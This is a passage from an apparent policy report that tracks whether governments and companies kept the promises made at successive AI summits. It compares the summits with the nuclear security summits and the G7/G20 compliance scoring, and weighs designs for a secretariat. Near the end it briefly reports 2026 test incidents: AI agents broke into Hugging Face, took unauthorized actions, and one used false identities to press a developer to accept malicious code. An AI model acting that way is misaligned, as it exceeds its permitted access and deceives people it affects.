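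The proposals count as *lapsed*. Two summits have passed, and the 27 governments and the EU have published neither a proposal nor an explanation of why they did not produce one, though officials may have exchanged drafts privately. The promised collaboration with companies and researchers counts as *changed*, because it continued as a study of expert opinion rather than as preparation for an agreement. Governments could argue that they broke no promise, since they had stated only an "ambition".

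### Testing models before release

The testing plan from Bletchley has a better record, partly because one government immediately set up an institute to carry it out. Ten countries and the EU discussed the plan with companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government summarized the result as an agreement to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". The session's statement is more cautious. In it, according to the UK government, governments recognized their "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders test models developed in their own countries for risks to national security, safety and society.

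Governments also planned to invest in their own testing staff "depending on their circumstances", work towards shared methods and pass results on to other countries where a model would be used. The plan had no timetable apart from a first milestone for the British institute, which was to be ready for the next generation of models.

By February 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025) counted Britain's role in testing as part of the Bletchley legacy. Britain has *kept* its part of the testing promise, although its institute's access to models still depends on companies and the US government. The American center also tests models under voluntary agreements, but it is *unclear* how far the other nine parties test models before release. Most of them took part in the Network's joint exercises, but the models named in the published results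 were already available to the public.

It is also unclear whether governments share results as they planned, because they would probably do so in confidence. In 2026 the US government briefly tried to keep new models from the British institute, which went against the spirit of the plan.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, written before the Paris summit, expected summits every six to twelve months to coordinate the institutes' testing. The summits have not done so, but the institutes have coordinated some of the testing themselves through the Network. This is one reason the work could continue when the summits turned to other subjects.

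At Bletchley, governments also agreed to discuss a set of stronger policies again at the summits in South Korea and France. Some of these subjects came up again. Fair access to AI was prominent at both summits, and the Paris signatories promoted open models, which participants at Bletchley had discussed as both a risk and a benefit. Neither the Seoul ministerial text nor the Paris statement addresses whether voluntary promises need a legal basis or whether developers should have to prove that a model is safe. Whether governments kept this promise is *unclear*, because they had agreed only to discuss these ideas and may have done so in private.

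### Promises with a date from Paris

The Paris statement sets no deadlines. The clearest date attached to a Paris output was 10 April 2025, when the IEA planned to launch its observatory on energy and AI. Whether that launch happened as planned is *unclear*. Governments also named four events in 2025 where they would follow up on their commitments, including the Kigali summit and AI for Good. All four had their own organizers and programs, and there is no published account of governments reporting on their Paris promises at any of them, so whether they followed up is also *unclear*.

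One promise in the Paris statement did produce visible results. The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel at the UN. A UN resolution then created both, and the first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. The promise counts as *kept*, but governments had already made it at the UN, which also had the staff and procedures to carry it out.

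### Who keeps the record?

No host appears to have published a progress report on its predecessors' promises. Britain keeps an online list of the companies that signed in Seoul, and India published a collection of outcome documents from its own summit. Neither records which earlier government promises later hosts kept. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) also found no framework for tracking results from one summit to the next. They work for civil society and academic groups that want more influence over the summits, but their description matches the public record.

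Outside groups have filled part of the gap. Before the Paris summit, Bello reviewed progress since Bletchley in about a page and asked the French to announce future hosts early so that hosts could share knowledge. The most detailed checks have been on companies, whose safety frameworks are easier to find and compare than the actions of 28 governments.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies and civil society groups, made the most ambitious offer. A week after the New Delhi summit, it promised to track progress on "past and future commitments" from all the summits and report the status of each. Its *Building Momentum* also announced regular calls to prepare recommendations for the Swiss hosts. The organization planned to discuss progress with others at AI for Good and the UN Dialogue in the summer of 2026.

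That July it launched the Global AI Progress Hub in Geneva. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026) describes the Hub as a public tracker where organizations can share their work and progress. Partnership on AI quotes its head, Rebecca Finlay, as saying the field lacked proof, "a verified, shared baseline" of good practice. The Hub could reveal useful information about companies, but someone would still need to verify the self-reported entries, and they are not a check on what governments promised in Seoul.

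By December 2026 there was no sign of a published summit-by-summit assessment of government promises. The verdict on the Partnership on AI's pledge is *unclear*, because the pledge set no deadline and the organization still has six months before Geneva. The pledge also gives the organization no power to make governments answer its questions. If officials ignore them, it can report that they didn't answer, but it cannot put the matter on the summit's agenda.

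### Promises that faced the same change of host

Most promises made in Seoul did not fail when France took over as host, so a change of host is not enough to end a promise. The table compares the main government promises that have been through at least one handover.

| Promise | Made at | Who carried it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific report | Bletchley | British ministry and Bengio's team | Kept |
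| Testing before release | Bletchley | British institute; less clear elsewhere | Kept in Britain, otherwise unclear |
| Return to stronger policies | Bletchley | Left to the next hosts | Unclear |
| Network of institutes | Seoul | The institutes | Changed |
| Guidelines for safety testing | Seoul | The institutes | Kept |
| Threshold proposals | Seoul | None named | Lapsed |
| Public-interest AI platform | Paris | Current AI | Kept |
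| Coalition for sustainable AI | Paris | France, UNEP and the ITU | Kept |
| Observatory on energy and AI | Paris | IEA | Unclear |
| Network of observatories on work | Paris | None named | Unclear |

The promises in the Seoul ministerial statement are the most useful to compare, because the same ministers signed them all on the same day and handed them all to France. The ministers planned to work on testing guidelines "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", and the institutes later published guidance. They also resolved to support future scientific reports, which already had a chair and the support of a British ministry. They set a deadline for thresholds and named several groups to work with, but did not say who would write the thresholds.

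No promise that lacked a carrier is known to have been kept. This fits what theorists of informal organizations would expect, but the pattern rests on only three promises, two of them *unclear*. Promises with a carrier can lapse too. Each of the twenty companies that signed in Seoul was responsible for its own safety framework, and six let that promise lapse.

Every promise in the table has also faced a change of host, so the effect of a handover can't be measured against similar promises under a host that stayed. The closest comparison is the move from Bletchley to Seoul, when Britain remained as co-host and the agenda changed relatively little. But only six months passed between those summits, so the promises had less time to lapse.

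### Four other explanations

The change of administration in Washington is the most obvious rival explanation. If it were the main cause, the work should have gone well until January 2025 and then stalled, especially where it needed American support. The renaming of the Network and the US withdrawal from the second scientific report fit this explanation, as does Vice President Vance's statement to delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety.

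The change of US administration explains the lapse of the thresholds promise less well. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and governments that meant to present proposals there should have had drafts by then. None had published one in the eight months before he took office. The new administration may have prevented a last-minute effort and influenced the final wording of the Paris statement, but the work was already behind schedule.

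Hosts' priorities fit the early timing better than the change of US administration does. If those priorities determined whether promises lasted, promises should weaken once a new host chooses its theme, whoever governs in Washington. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* dates the name "AI Action Summit" to when France was awarded the event. The Seoul ministers were already using it in May 2024, eight months before Trump's inauguration. CSIS interprets the new name as a move from safety towards AI adoption, in line with President Macron's wish to convey optimism.

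France still addressed safety through a working group and an official side event on thresholds. But ministers had reserved the decision on thresholds for themselves, so experts at a side event could not settle it. This is the best evidence that the change of host mattered, because a French government that wanted an agreement on thresholds could have put it on the ministers' agenda and asked officials to draft one in the summer of 2024.

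Vague wording is another possible cause, but it does more to explain why nobody had to answer for the missing proposals than why nobody wrote them. If vague wording made promises lapse, it should do so equally under any host, and the most precise promises should be kept best. Yet the ministers' plans for testing were just as vague, with phrases such as "as appropriate", and the institutes carried them out. The companies' promise to publish a framework was precise and had a firm deadline, but eight of the twenty signatories did not properly keep it.

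If competing talks at the UN or between two countries had taken over the work, the thresholds should have turned up there. The UN's plans for a panel and a dialogue date from September 2024, when the OECD was collecting views, and may have taken up some officials' time. But the first Dialogue met 17 months after the Paris summit, too late to explain the missed deadline. The dispute between Washington and London over access to new models began in September 2026, so it cannot explain why no government had revived the promise in New Delhi seven months earlier. Preparations for the UN's panel and Dialogue may have contributed to that failure, although the New Delhi Declaration mentions neither. The EU had its own law with a threshold based on computing power, so its members had less need of a shared one.

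The difficulty of the task explains the lapse at least as well as any of these four. The ministers gave themselves less than nine months to agree on how much risk is acceptable, a question that still divided the OECD's experts in autumn 2024. A more enthusiastic host would have helped, but might have obtained only a general statement or a list of dangerous capabilities. Testing guidelines were easier because institutes could agree on how to run a test without agreeing on what level of danger should stop a release.

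### Would a carrier have saved the thresholds?

Comparing promises that had staff and money with those that didn't has a selection problem, because governments give these resources to the promises they already want to keep. If ministers care about five of ten promises, give each of those five a small team, and only those five survive, the teams will seem to have made the difference. But the ministries might have kept the same five going in another way, and a team working on one of the others might have got no response from ministers.

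Many of the successful cases had a willing sponsor as well as a capable organization, so they can't show how much the organization contributed by itself. Britain wanted a scientific report and paid for one, and France wanted a fund for public-interest AI and helped pay for one. The survival of both shows that outputs with this combination can outlast a summit.

The OECD's work on thresholds comes closest to separating the two. The OECD is a standing organization with expert staff, and it took up the subject without any visible push from ministers to finish it. Its staff ran a consultation, completed a survey and organized a discussion in Paris, so the research continued through the handover. But they had no authority to decide how much risk 27 governments should accept. An organization assigned to carry the promise forward could have written a draft and asked ministers to respond. Governments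 would then at least have had to accept it, reject it or openly ignore it.

A better test would be a project whose sponsor loses interest after the money and staff are in place. If Macron's successor cuts France's support for Current AI and the foundation continues with other funders' money, that would be stronger evidence that the organization carrying out a promise affects whether it lasts.

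## What do other summit series show about working without a secretariat?

Governments in other summit series have kept many promises without a secretariat, partly because leaders wanted progress to report at the next summit. The Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016 produced hundreds of pledges and regular reports on them. After the series ended, existing organizations continued their routine work but started little new. The G7 and G20 still meet every year, and researchers in Toronto put average compliance at 78 percent for G7 members and 71 percent for G20 members. Those averages overstate members' success because a half-kept promise gets half credit and many of the promises are easy to keep.

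### The Nuclear Security Summits

President Barack Obama proposed the first Nuclear Security Summit in a speech in Prague in April 2009. He feared that terrorists would steal material for a nuclear bomb, and set the goal of securing all vulnerable material worldwide within four years. Delegations from 47 countries met in Washington in 2010. Three more summits followed at two-year intervals, the last in Washington in 2016.

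Governments at these summits could make specific promises without first getting every other country to agree. Leaders brought "house gifts", pledges about their own countries, such as switching a research reactor to fuel that is useless for a bomb. Groups of countries also brought "gift baskets", joint pledges that others could join later. In 2014, for example, 35 countries signed a joint statement on strengthening nuclear security, and China, India and Jordan joined two years later, according to NTI's *2016 Nuclear Security Summit Progress Report*.

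Governments then had to report their progress at the next summit. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, lists these progress reports among the main elements of the 2016 meeting.

Tobey (2016), in *Descending From the Summit*, counts nearly 300 national pledges and nearly 50 joint ones. Tobey, who helped run American nuclear security programs until 2009, thinks the reports worked because no leader wanted to arrive with nothing to show. Many projects were already in preparation but lacked final approval, and a summit date gave officials a reason to finish them. During the series, 13 countries and Taiwan gave up all their highly enriched uranium, which, along with plutonium, was the material that worried Obama most.

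The summits don't deserve all the credit for this. American programs had already helped convert 52 research reactors to safer fuel by the end of 2008. The pace then halved, from 18 conversions in the five years before the series to 9 between 2009 and 2014. Some of the remaining reactors were technically hard to convert, and others closed instead, but the summits did not speed up every part of the work.

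Nuclear security also suits voluntary pledges unusually well. A country that guards its uranium better is safer even if its neighbors do nothing, so it loses little by going first. Tobey contrasts this with arms control, trade and carbon emissions, where a government that acts alone can put itself at a disadvantage.

### What happened when the summits stopped

By 2016 the series was losing support. Russia, which holds more nuclear material than any other country, boycotted the last summit, and Belgium's chief negotiator complained of "summit fatigue". The final communiqué (govinfo, 2016) announced the end of the process "in this format" and came with five voluntary action plans. Tobey counts 137 commitments in them.

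The plans supported the United Nations, Interpol, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and two partnerships of governments. Summit participants made up only part of each body's membership, so they could not give these bodies orders, only promise to support certain steps as members. Roth and Bunn checked the results almost four years later in *Assessing Progress on Nuclear Security Action Plans*.

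| Body | Progress by early 2020 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Some activity in all 13 areas of its plan | A stronger role and more money |
| Interpol | Most of the planned steps, including training and better data on incidents | An online course, which it left unfinished |
| United Nations | A review meeting on the nuclear terrorism convention, and 12 new parties to it | Any visible rise in contributions to the fund named in the plan |
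| Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism | Steady support from members and work on detection and response | Evidence of better security at nuclear sites |
| Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction | Projects worth tens of millions of dollars | A fund for urgent projects, new members and more attention from G7 leaders |

The IAEA mattered most because summit participants wanted it to play the central role. It kept publishing guidance and sending experts to review countries' nuclear security at about the same rate as before. But its nuclear security division spent €24 million in 2018–19, down from €38 million two years earlier. Ministers still met at IAEA conferences, but in 2016 they read out five-minute statements and made no major new commitments.

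Part of the IAEA's difficulty was political. Some of its member states had not been invited to the summits and did not want decisions made there to determine the agency's program, so the agency rarely mentioned the summits. Interpol had an easier time because the plan's drafters had worked closely with its staff and included what the staff already hoped to do. The staff then used the plan to guide their work. Orchestration theory would predict both results.

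Officials who had prepared the summits also continued to meet, in a Nuclear Security Contact Group that began with 40 countries, Interpol and the UN. World Nuclear News' *Leaders pledge to build on security summit series* reports that the group's tasks included "promoting and assessing" the fulfilment of earlier promises, and that it could recommend new summits. No AI summit has left a group with such a task. Tobey thought in 2016 that the Contact Group might become one of the series' most important legacies if senior American diplomats stayed interested.

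Roth and Bunn found the Contact Group useful but slow. They called it perhaps the best forum left for discussing next steps, but could not tell whether it had influenced any government's decisions. Its members no longer had a summit deadline or direct access to leaders. Across all the bodies, Roth and Bunn found no new international decisions, commitments or initiatives on nuclear security in the four years after the last summit.

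The nuclear summits come close to showing what happens when the political sponsor leaves but the staff and much of the money remain, which the AI summits have not yet tested. Routine work survived, but most new tasks did not. The test is imperfect because relations between Russia and the United States were also collapsing, and weeks before the last summit Obama himself had proposed a 24 percent cut in American funding for nuclear security cooperation. Roth, Bunn and Tobey also worked at the same Harvard center, and Bunn and a colleague had originally proposed the goal of securing all material within four years, so the three were likely to judge modest results severely.

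### How the G7 and G20 keep track of their work

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its leaders have met since the financial crisis of 2008 and have chosen to work without a secretariat. In a 2025 survey, 80 percent of members found the current level of informality appropriate, according to the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review Final Report* (2025). Members credit this informality with helping them react quickly to the financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

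The G20 relies on its sherpas, the officials who represent their leaders in the preparations, for much of its institutional memory. They meet during the year and oversee more than 20 working groups, many of which lead up to a meeting of ministers. Successive presidencies also coordinate as a troika. The review quoted in Eastleigh Voice's *South Africa warns G20 risks irrelevance without sharper focus* describes this arrangement as valuable because the G20 has no permanent staff.

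These arrangements leave large gaps. A majority of members named poor continuity from year to year as one reason for the G20's declining effectiveness. According to Business Report (2025), new presidencies often start initiatives without enough time or political backing to carry them out. The review recommended creating a central online archive for final documents and drafts, 17 years after the leaders' summits began.

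Some members want the troika to set shared objectives for all three presidencies, but many others insist that each host must remain free to choose its agenda. A troika also needs all three governments to cooperate. In 2025 the United States, which was due to take over the presidency from South Africa, boycotted South Africa's summit. *The Substantial Performance of the G20's 2025 Johannesburg Summit* (Kirton, 2025) describes how the other members went ahead without it.

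International organizations do some of the work a secretariat would do. The OECD, the International Monetary Fund and others write background papers, help put decisions into practice and monitor the results. In tax policy, the OECD runs a joint program with the G20 against companies that shift profits to low-tax countries. G20 leaders also based their 2019 AI principles on the OECD's, and three quarters of members now call those principles a milestone. The OECD helped prepare the review, so it is partly praising itself when it praises such organizations, but governments do use the tax program and the AI principles.

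The G7 also has no secretariat, but its membership is fixed at seven countries and the EU. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) shows how little a fixed membership does to protect a subject from neglect. In 2018, under Canada's presidency, G7 leaders made 24 commitments on AI, 21 of them concerned with risks. They made two in the next four years. When Canada hosted again in 2025, the leaders' statement on AI contained 47 commitments, and only eight mentioned any risk. The AI summits made much the same turn from risk to opportunity as they changed hosts, but Canada hosted the G7 in both 2018 and 2025, so a new host is clearly not the only possible cause.

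### How researchers in Toronto score promises

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has checked every year since 1996 whether G7 members have kept their leaders' promises. A sister group has covered the G20 since its first leaders' summit. Scholars, students and other volunteers do the work, and their websites also collect the official documents. For both the G7 and the G20, a university provides much of the public record that a secretariat would normally keep.

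The researchers break each summit's texts into separate commitments and choose a few to follow. For the 2025 G7 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, they chose 20 of 148. They then search public sources for what each member has done about each chosen commitment, and give the member +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. They convert an average score *S* to a percentage *P* with the formula *P* = 50 × (*S* + 1).

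One promise at Kananaskis was to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals. The researchers gave five members 0 and three members −1, for an average of −0.375. That converts to 31 percent, although no member had fully complied.

A score of 70 percent can mean that governments fully kept 40 percent of their promises and partly kept the rest, or that they fully kept 70 percent and broke the other 30. On the same scale, the promise AI companies made in Seoul to publish safety frameworks scores 65 percent. Of the twenty signatories, twelve eventually published a framework, two published a related document, which counts as half, and six published nothing. The score is close to the G20's average, even though eight companies did not properly keep the promise.

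Compliance scores have recently fallen in both the G7 and the G20. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the Kananaskis summit 80 percent, after four summits in a row at 90 or above. *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) gives G20 members 70 percent on the promises made in Rio, down from 85 percent for the previous year's summit. The US score fell from 94 to 27 percent. Most of the period assessed for Rio came after Donald Trump returned to office, so a new government in one member country can matter as much as a new host.

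### Why the scores need caution

Many of the promises are so vague that a government could hardly break them. At Kananaskis, leaders reiterated "our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East" and scored 81 percent. The minerals roadmap, which is easy to check because the document either exists or doesn't, got the lowest score of all 20. The G7's high average on AI, 92 percent, comes from only four promises. Members scored 100 percent on one of them, a 2019 promise to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI".

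The choice of commitments also affects the results. Wu and Kaur followed 13 of the 174 commitments made in Rio, and only considered those that governments could at least partly fulfil within a year, which leaves out slow and difficult work. The researchers also favor subjects that matter to the host, which may be one reason Brazil tied for first and Canada came second when they hosted.

The coders have to decide what separates partial from full compliance, and two careful people could disagree. The coders also depend on public information, so governments that publicize their work well have an advantage over those that don't. And they score actions that governments might have taken without any summit. For instance, all G7 members got full marks for border management in 2025, but most governments try to control their borders anyway.

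The published results also contain ordinary errors. In the table of past results, Wu and Kaur give the United States −0.38 for the 2021 summit in Rome and print 81 percent beside it, but the formula gives 31 percent. The researchers invite corrections, and readers can find such mistakes because the method and individual scores are public.

### Do deadlines and ministers' meetings help?

Toronto researchers have also studied which features of a promise go with higher compliance, and *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance* (Kirton 2026) collects their results. G20 members comply better with climate promises that have short deadlines, and deadlines also go with better compliance on reform of the international financial institutions. Compliance scores on climate, the environment, infrastructure and employment are higher when the responsible ministers meet. Naming an international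 organization in the text also helps on climate and gender equality.

Having a major organization work on a subject seems to make only a small difference to compliance. Kirton matched six subjects with major organizations, such as taxation with the OECD, and found average compliance of 74 percent, compared with 71 percent for all subjects. Trade and development scored below average even though the World Trade Organization and the World Bank work on them full time. Macroeconomic policy had the highest score, 81 percent, and the other five subjects average about 72 percent.

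These are correlations, and they have the same selection problem as the AI promises. Ministers tend to meet about subjects their governments already care about, and leaders may set deadlines only when they expect to keep them. Some samples are also very small. The infrastructure findings come from nine assessments, and researchers who test many possible causes on nine cases will probably find one that fits by chance. The results also conflict in places. More commitments on a subject usually go with better compliance, but on development they go with worse compliance.

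A deadline can work when ministers are responsible for meeting it, as a G7 example shows. In June 2025, leaders at Kananaskis told their ministers to deliver a work plan on AI and energy before the end of the year. Energy and environment ministers published one at a meeting in Toronto at the end of October. The threshold proposals planned in Seoul also had a deadline, but no one was responsible for writing them, though a work plan is also much easier to agree on than thresholds.

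### What carries over to the AI summits

National progress reports would be the easiest practice for the AI summits to copy. Each government writes its own, so the next host only has to ask for them and set aside time to discuss them. The reports put the most pressure on governments at the nuclear summits because leaders had to present the results to other leaders. The ministers meeting in Geneva may feel less pressure. Because governments would be reporting on themselves, someone outside government would also need to check the reports. The Toronto method could provide that check if the promises were specific enough to score.

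House gifts, the voluntary national pledges made at the Nuclear Security Summits, are a promising model for spreading AI testing but a poor one for agreeing on when companies must stop developing powerful models. A government that builds up its own testing team benefits whatever other countries do, just as it would from better locks on its uranium stores. Limits on developing powerful models are closer to arms control or trade, because a country that restrains only its own companies may lose business to others.

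The nuclear series also had advantages that the AI summits lack. The United States started it, hosted it twice and pressed other governments to bring pledges. Britain played a similar part only at the first two AI summits. The nuclear summits could also rely on the IAEA, which already had inspectors, technical guidance and almost every relevant country among its members. The network of AI safety institutes is a much weaker equivalent.

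Even the IAEA struggled with tasks set at a meeting that many of its members had not been invited to. An AI summit that handed work to the OECD or GPAI would face a similar objection from members it had left out. Interpol's experience suggests that staff at the organization receiving the task should at least help write it before leaders announce it.

The G7 and G20 are harder to copy because their members are fixed. Researchers can score the same governments every year, and a government that breaks a promise must face the others again at the next summit. The signatories of the AI texts change from summit to summit, so a progress report in Geneva would first have to list who promised what.

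None of these series offers a tested way to follow up on what companies promise. Nuclear companies made their own joint commitments at an industry summit alongside the leaders' meeting, and the Toronto researchers score only governments and the two regional unions. At the AI summits, companies made some of the most precise promises, and several of these companies are based in countries whose governments do not want to enforce those promises.

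## Would a secretariat for the AI summits help?

A small permanent team would probably help hosts track the promises made at earlier AI summits, and it would cost little compared with a summit. It could not make governments or companies keep those promises. When AI agents broke into outside computer systems in 2026, governments responded through the UN, in bilateral talks and at home. A summit team might have made that response faster and better informed, but it could not have investigated the companies or changed the US government's mind.

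### Three ways to run the series

In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues compare three designs. The lightest leaves nearly everything to the host, perhaps with a small working group and some help from the previous and next hosts. The G7 and G20 work this way, and the AI summits roughly do too. This design is cheap and lets a host react quickly, but record-keeping is patchy and knowledge is lost when staff leave. It also becomes harder to manage as more countries take part.

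A middle option is to keep a small core team for several summits, alongside staff appointed by each host. The team maintains the records and procedures, while the host still shapes the agenda and invites the guests. Governments can enlarge the team later if they find it useful. However, the team needs steady funding, and this arrangement may react more slowly than a host acting alone.

The heaviest design is a full secretariat independent of any host, with its own staff and money, probably inside an international organization. It would offer the most continuity and could track promises with some authority. But governments would first have to negotiate who pays for it and who controls it, and whoever houses it might gain influence over the summits. Governments usually sign a treaty and create a secretariat under it, which then organizes the meetings, as with the yearly UN climate conferences.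 The AI summits would have to reverse this order because their meetings came first.

Velasco and colleagues recommend the core team as part of a larger package. Three successive hosts would plan together as a troika, a method borrowed from the EU, where three successive presidencies share an 18-month program. A multi-year agenda would set out what the summits should achieve. Between the yearly summits, ministers and technical experts would hold interim meetings to check progress on earlier promises.

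They would also split the participants into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the most advanced AI and consist of a core group of governments, with the leading companies possibly as observers. Track 2 would cover AI in the public interest and be open to many more countries. A committee of Track 1 governments would set the Track 1 agenda, and the host would set the Track 2 agenda.

The proposed Track 1 list has fifteen countries and the EU. It includes China, India and the United States but no country from Africa or Latin America. Switzerland is not on it either. Under the proposal, only Track 1 countries could bid to host, so Geneva would have been ineligible unless Switzerland had joined the group first.

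The memo also leaves hosts with final authority over what their summits produce. Under this system, a committee could have put severe-risk thresholds on the agenda in Paris, but the French government could still have kept them out of the results.

### What governments have adopted

On 15 July 2026 Velasco and colleagues published an update, *One Year Later*. They welcome the growth in participation and the announcement of hosts through 2028. But they find that the series still relies on informal structures, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which they argue limits its long-term effect on policy. They ask again for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings.

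The table compares the original recommendations with the public record.

| Recommendation in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Choose hosts two years ahead | Partly adopted: 16 months' notice for Geneva, about two years for the Emirates |
| Keep a core team across summits | Not adopted |
| Have three hosts plan together | Informal contacts only |
| Agree on a multi-year agenda | None published |
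| Hold interim meetings to check progress | None known |
| Separate advanced AI from other subjects | Not adopted |
| Build regular links with the UN and the network of institutes | Some contact with the UN |

Contact with the UN was modest. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the Geneva summit, announced its dates at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

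Governments have mostly adopted early naming of hosts, the change that restricts hosts least. It gives a country more time to prepare, whereas a shared agenda or a committee would limit what it can do. Further early naming looks possible, because Swiss officials said in spring 2026 that Japan was also interested in hosting a later summit, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship*.

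### Would hosts still make the effort?

Hosts work hard on a summit because it is theirs. A prime minister who has chosen the subject and put the country's name on the event will call other leaders and press companies for promises. If a permanent office had already chosen the theme and the guests, the same prime minister might leave the job to a junior minister. Velasco and colleagues write that standard rules could weaken leaders' involvement, and that keeping governments committed matters more than any particular design.

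Their core team is meant to avoid the problem by leaving the theme and most of the invitations to the host. It is hard to imagine a few officials with a list of promises stopping Switzerland from campaigning to host the summit.

But a team with so little power would not have rescued the threshold proposals. Someone would have had to make ministers discuss them in Paris, and hosts would resist giving anyone that power. They are most likely to accept a team that can remind them of a promise but cannot make them act on it, which would still be better than having nobody to remind them.

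### Where would the team work?

The OECD has the staff and routines to run a secretariat, but China is not a member, which is an obstacle. Velasco and colleagues also warn that the choice of organization could damage trust.

The risk has grown since they wrote the memo. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese proposal with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a discussion in which experts noted that the organization had no Western participants and doubted that it involved clear commitments. Moving the AI summits into the OECD would put them in an office that China cannot join, alongside a new organization that Western governments have stayed out of. The summits would then lose one of their main attractions, which is that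 the United States and China have both endorsed some of the same texts.

A UN office would include all 193 member states, but it would also have to take instructions from them. The organizers of the Global Dialogue collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, computing power and institutions, while most other groups put safety first. A UN office could therefore reasonably spend most of its time on training and access to computing power. Few member states have an advanced AI developer to supervise, so following up on model testing might be a low priority.

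A narrow mandate could protect a UN team from some of this. The UN's scientific panel on AI has shown that a UN body can focus on a specific problem with advanced systems. But the panel's experts assess evidence, whereas officials tracking promises would have to say publicly when member governments had done nothing.

The core team could also work outside both organizations, with officials on loan from several governments, including China's. If the sixteen parties on the Track 1 list each paid €54,000 a year, which is what GPAI members paid before the merger, the team would have about €860,000 a year, a fraction of the CHF 6 million Switzerland expects to spend on the main event in Geneva. Agreeing on where to base the team and who would employ it would be harder than raising that money. Britain promised to find the International AI Safety Report a long-term international home and has not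 announced one, even though the report faces far less opposition than an office that checks on governments would.

### Could the UN Dialogue replace the summits?

Since July 2026, governments have had a UN forum, the Global Dialogue, that does much of what a reformed summit series would do. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, was open to all 193 UN members, as well as companies, researchers and civil society. The Dialogue is based on a General Assembly resolution, so it does not depend on any one country wanting to host it. DFRLab describes the move from national summits to the UN as a shift from "prestige diplomacy to collective governance".

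Another argument for choosing one forum is that ministers and company executives cannot attend every meeting about AI, and the second Dialogue will take place only a month before the Geneva summit. On this view, governments should improve the UN forum rather than set up a second office for a competing series.

However, according to Tanner and colleagues, the UN Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, while the scientific panel has three years. Unless the General Assembly extends the mandate, the Dialogue will end before the Emirates hold their summit in 2028. The United States also sent only a working-level delegation. Tanner and colleagues summarize a discussion among experts, some of whom thought the talks were abstract, though others saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. One suggested that the UN could coordinate the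 work of existing organizations.

Supporters of the summits have also argued that they give companies a larger role than other forums do. Before the Paris summit, Velasco wrote in *The AI Summit Series* that the safety commitments in Seoul could not have come from a meeting focused on states, such as the G7. This argument has weakened as companies have taken part in other forums. In June 2026 the G7 leaders held a working lunch with AI executives, and in July the ITU launched a commission in which heads of state sit with executives from companies including Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. That September, six technology companies made new promises at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

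The Dialogue therefore cannot yet replace the summits, but it makes a large summit with a broad agenda harder to justify. A meeting between a few governments and the companies they could regulate would overlap less with the Dialogue.

### Should the summits narrow their subject first?

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco argued that the summits should focus mainly on advanced AI and tie their agenda closely to the work of the safety institutes. She thought senior officials could not engage properly with all five workstreams the French organizers had planned. She also expected that hosts with fewer resources would struggle to build on earlier summits, and that promises on unrelated subjects would pile up until they became hard to track.

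A secretariat that opened now would inherit thresholds, energy statistics, job studies, language tests, a charter and several platforms. Its staff would probably make most progress on whatever was easiest to record, such as whether a website exists. If governments first decide what the summits are for, they can give a small team a job it can finish.

Velasco also suggested a cheaper option, joint working groups that continue from one summit to the next. A group on thresholds whose chair stayed on after Seoul might have done more to advance the ministers' proposals than a general secretariat.

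But a narrower series would lose participants. Many of the 90 states that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration came to discuss access to AI, and they may see little reason to attend a conference on testing frontier models. A close tie to the institutes would also create a problem with China, which is not in their network. And nobody can impose a narrower subject on the hosts. If Switzerland agreed to one in 2027, the Emirates could widen it again in 2028. Velasco and her colleagues later proposed two tracks, to keep a focused group without excluding the other governments, but this would make the inequality between governments official.

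### A test in the summer of 2026

Several incidents with AI agents in 2026 show how governments react to an urgent problem when the AI summits have no secretariat. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, and the British AI Security Institute did so on 4 August. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* cautions against treating the three cases as one, because they appear to have resulted from different failures.

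In the British case, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards. The agents took unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs. One agent used false identities to press a software developer to accept malicious code, but the developer refused, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

The table lists the main responses by governments and international bodies.

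| Date in 2026 | Response | Organized by |
|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Scientific brief on the Hugging Face incident | UN scientific panel |
| 22 September | Call for mandatory testing of frontier AI | 21 countries and the European Commission |
| 23 September | Security Council meeting | France, as president of the Council |
| Late September | Dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | United States and China |
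| 29 September | Voluntary accord with six companies | White House |
| 16 October | Voluntary guidance on agents that exceed their limits | Three US agencies |

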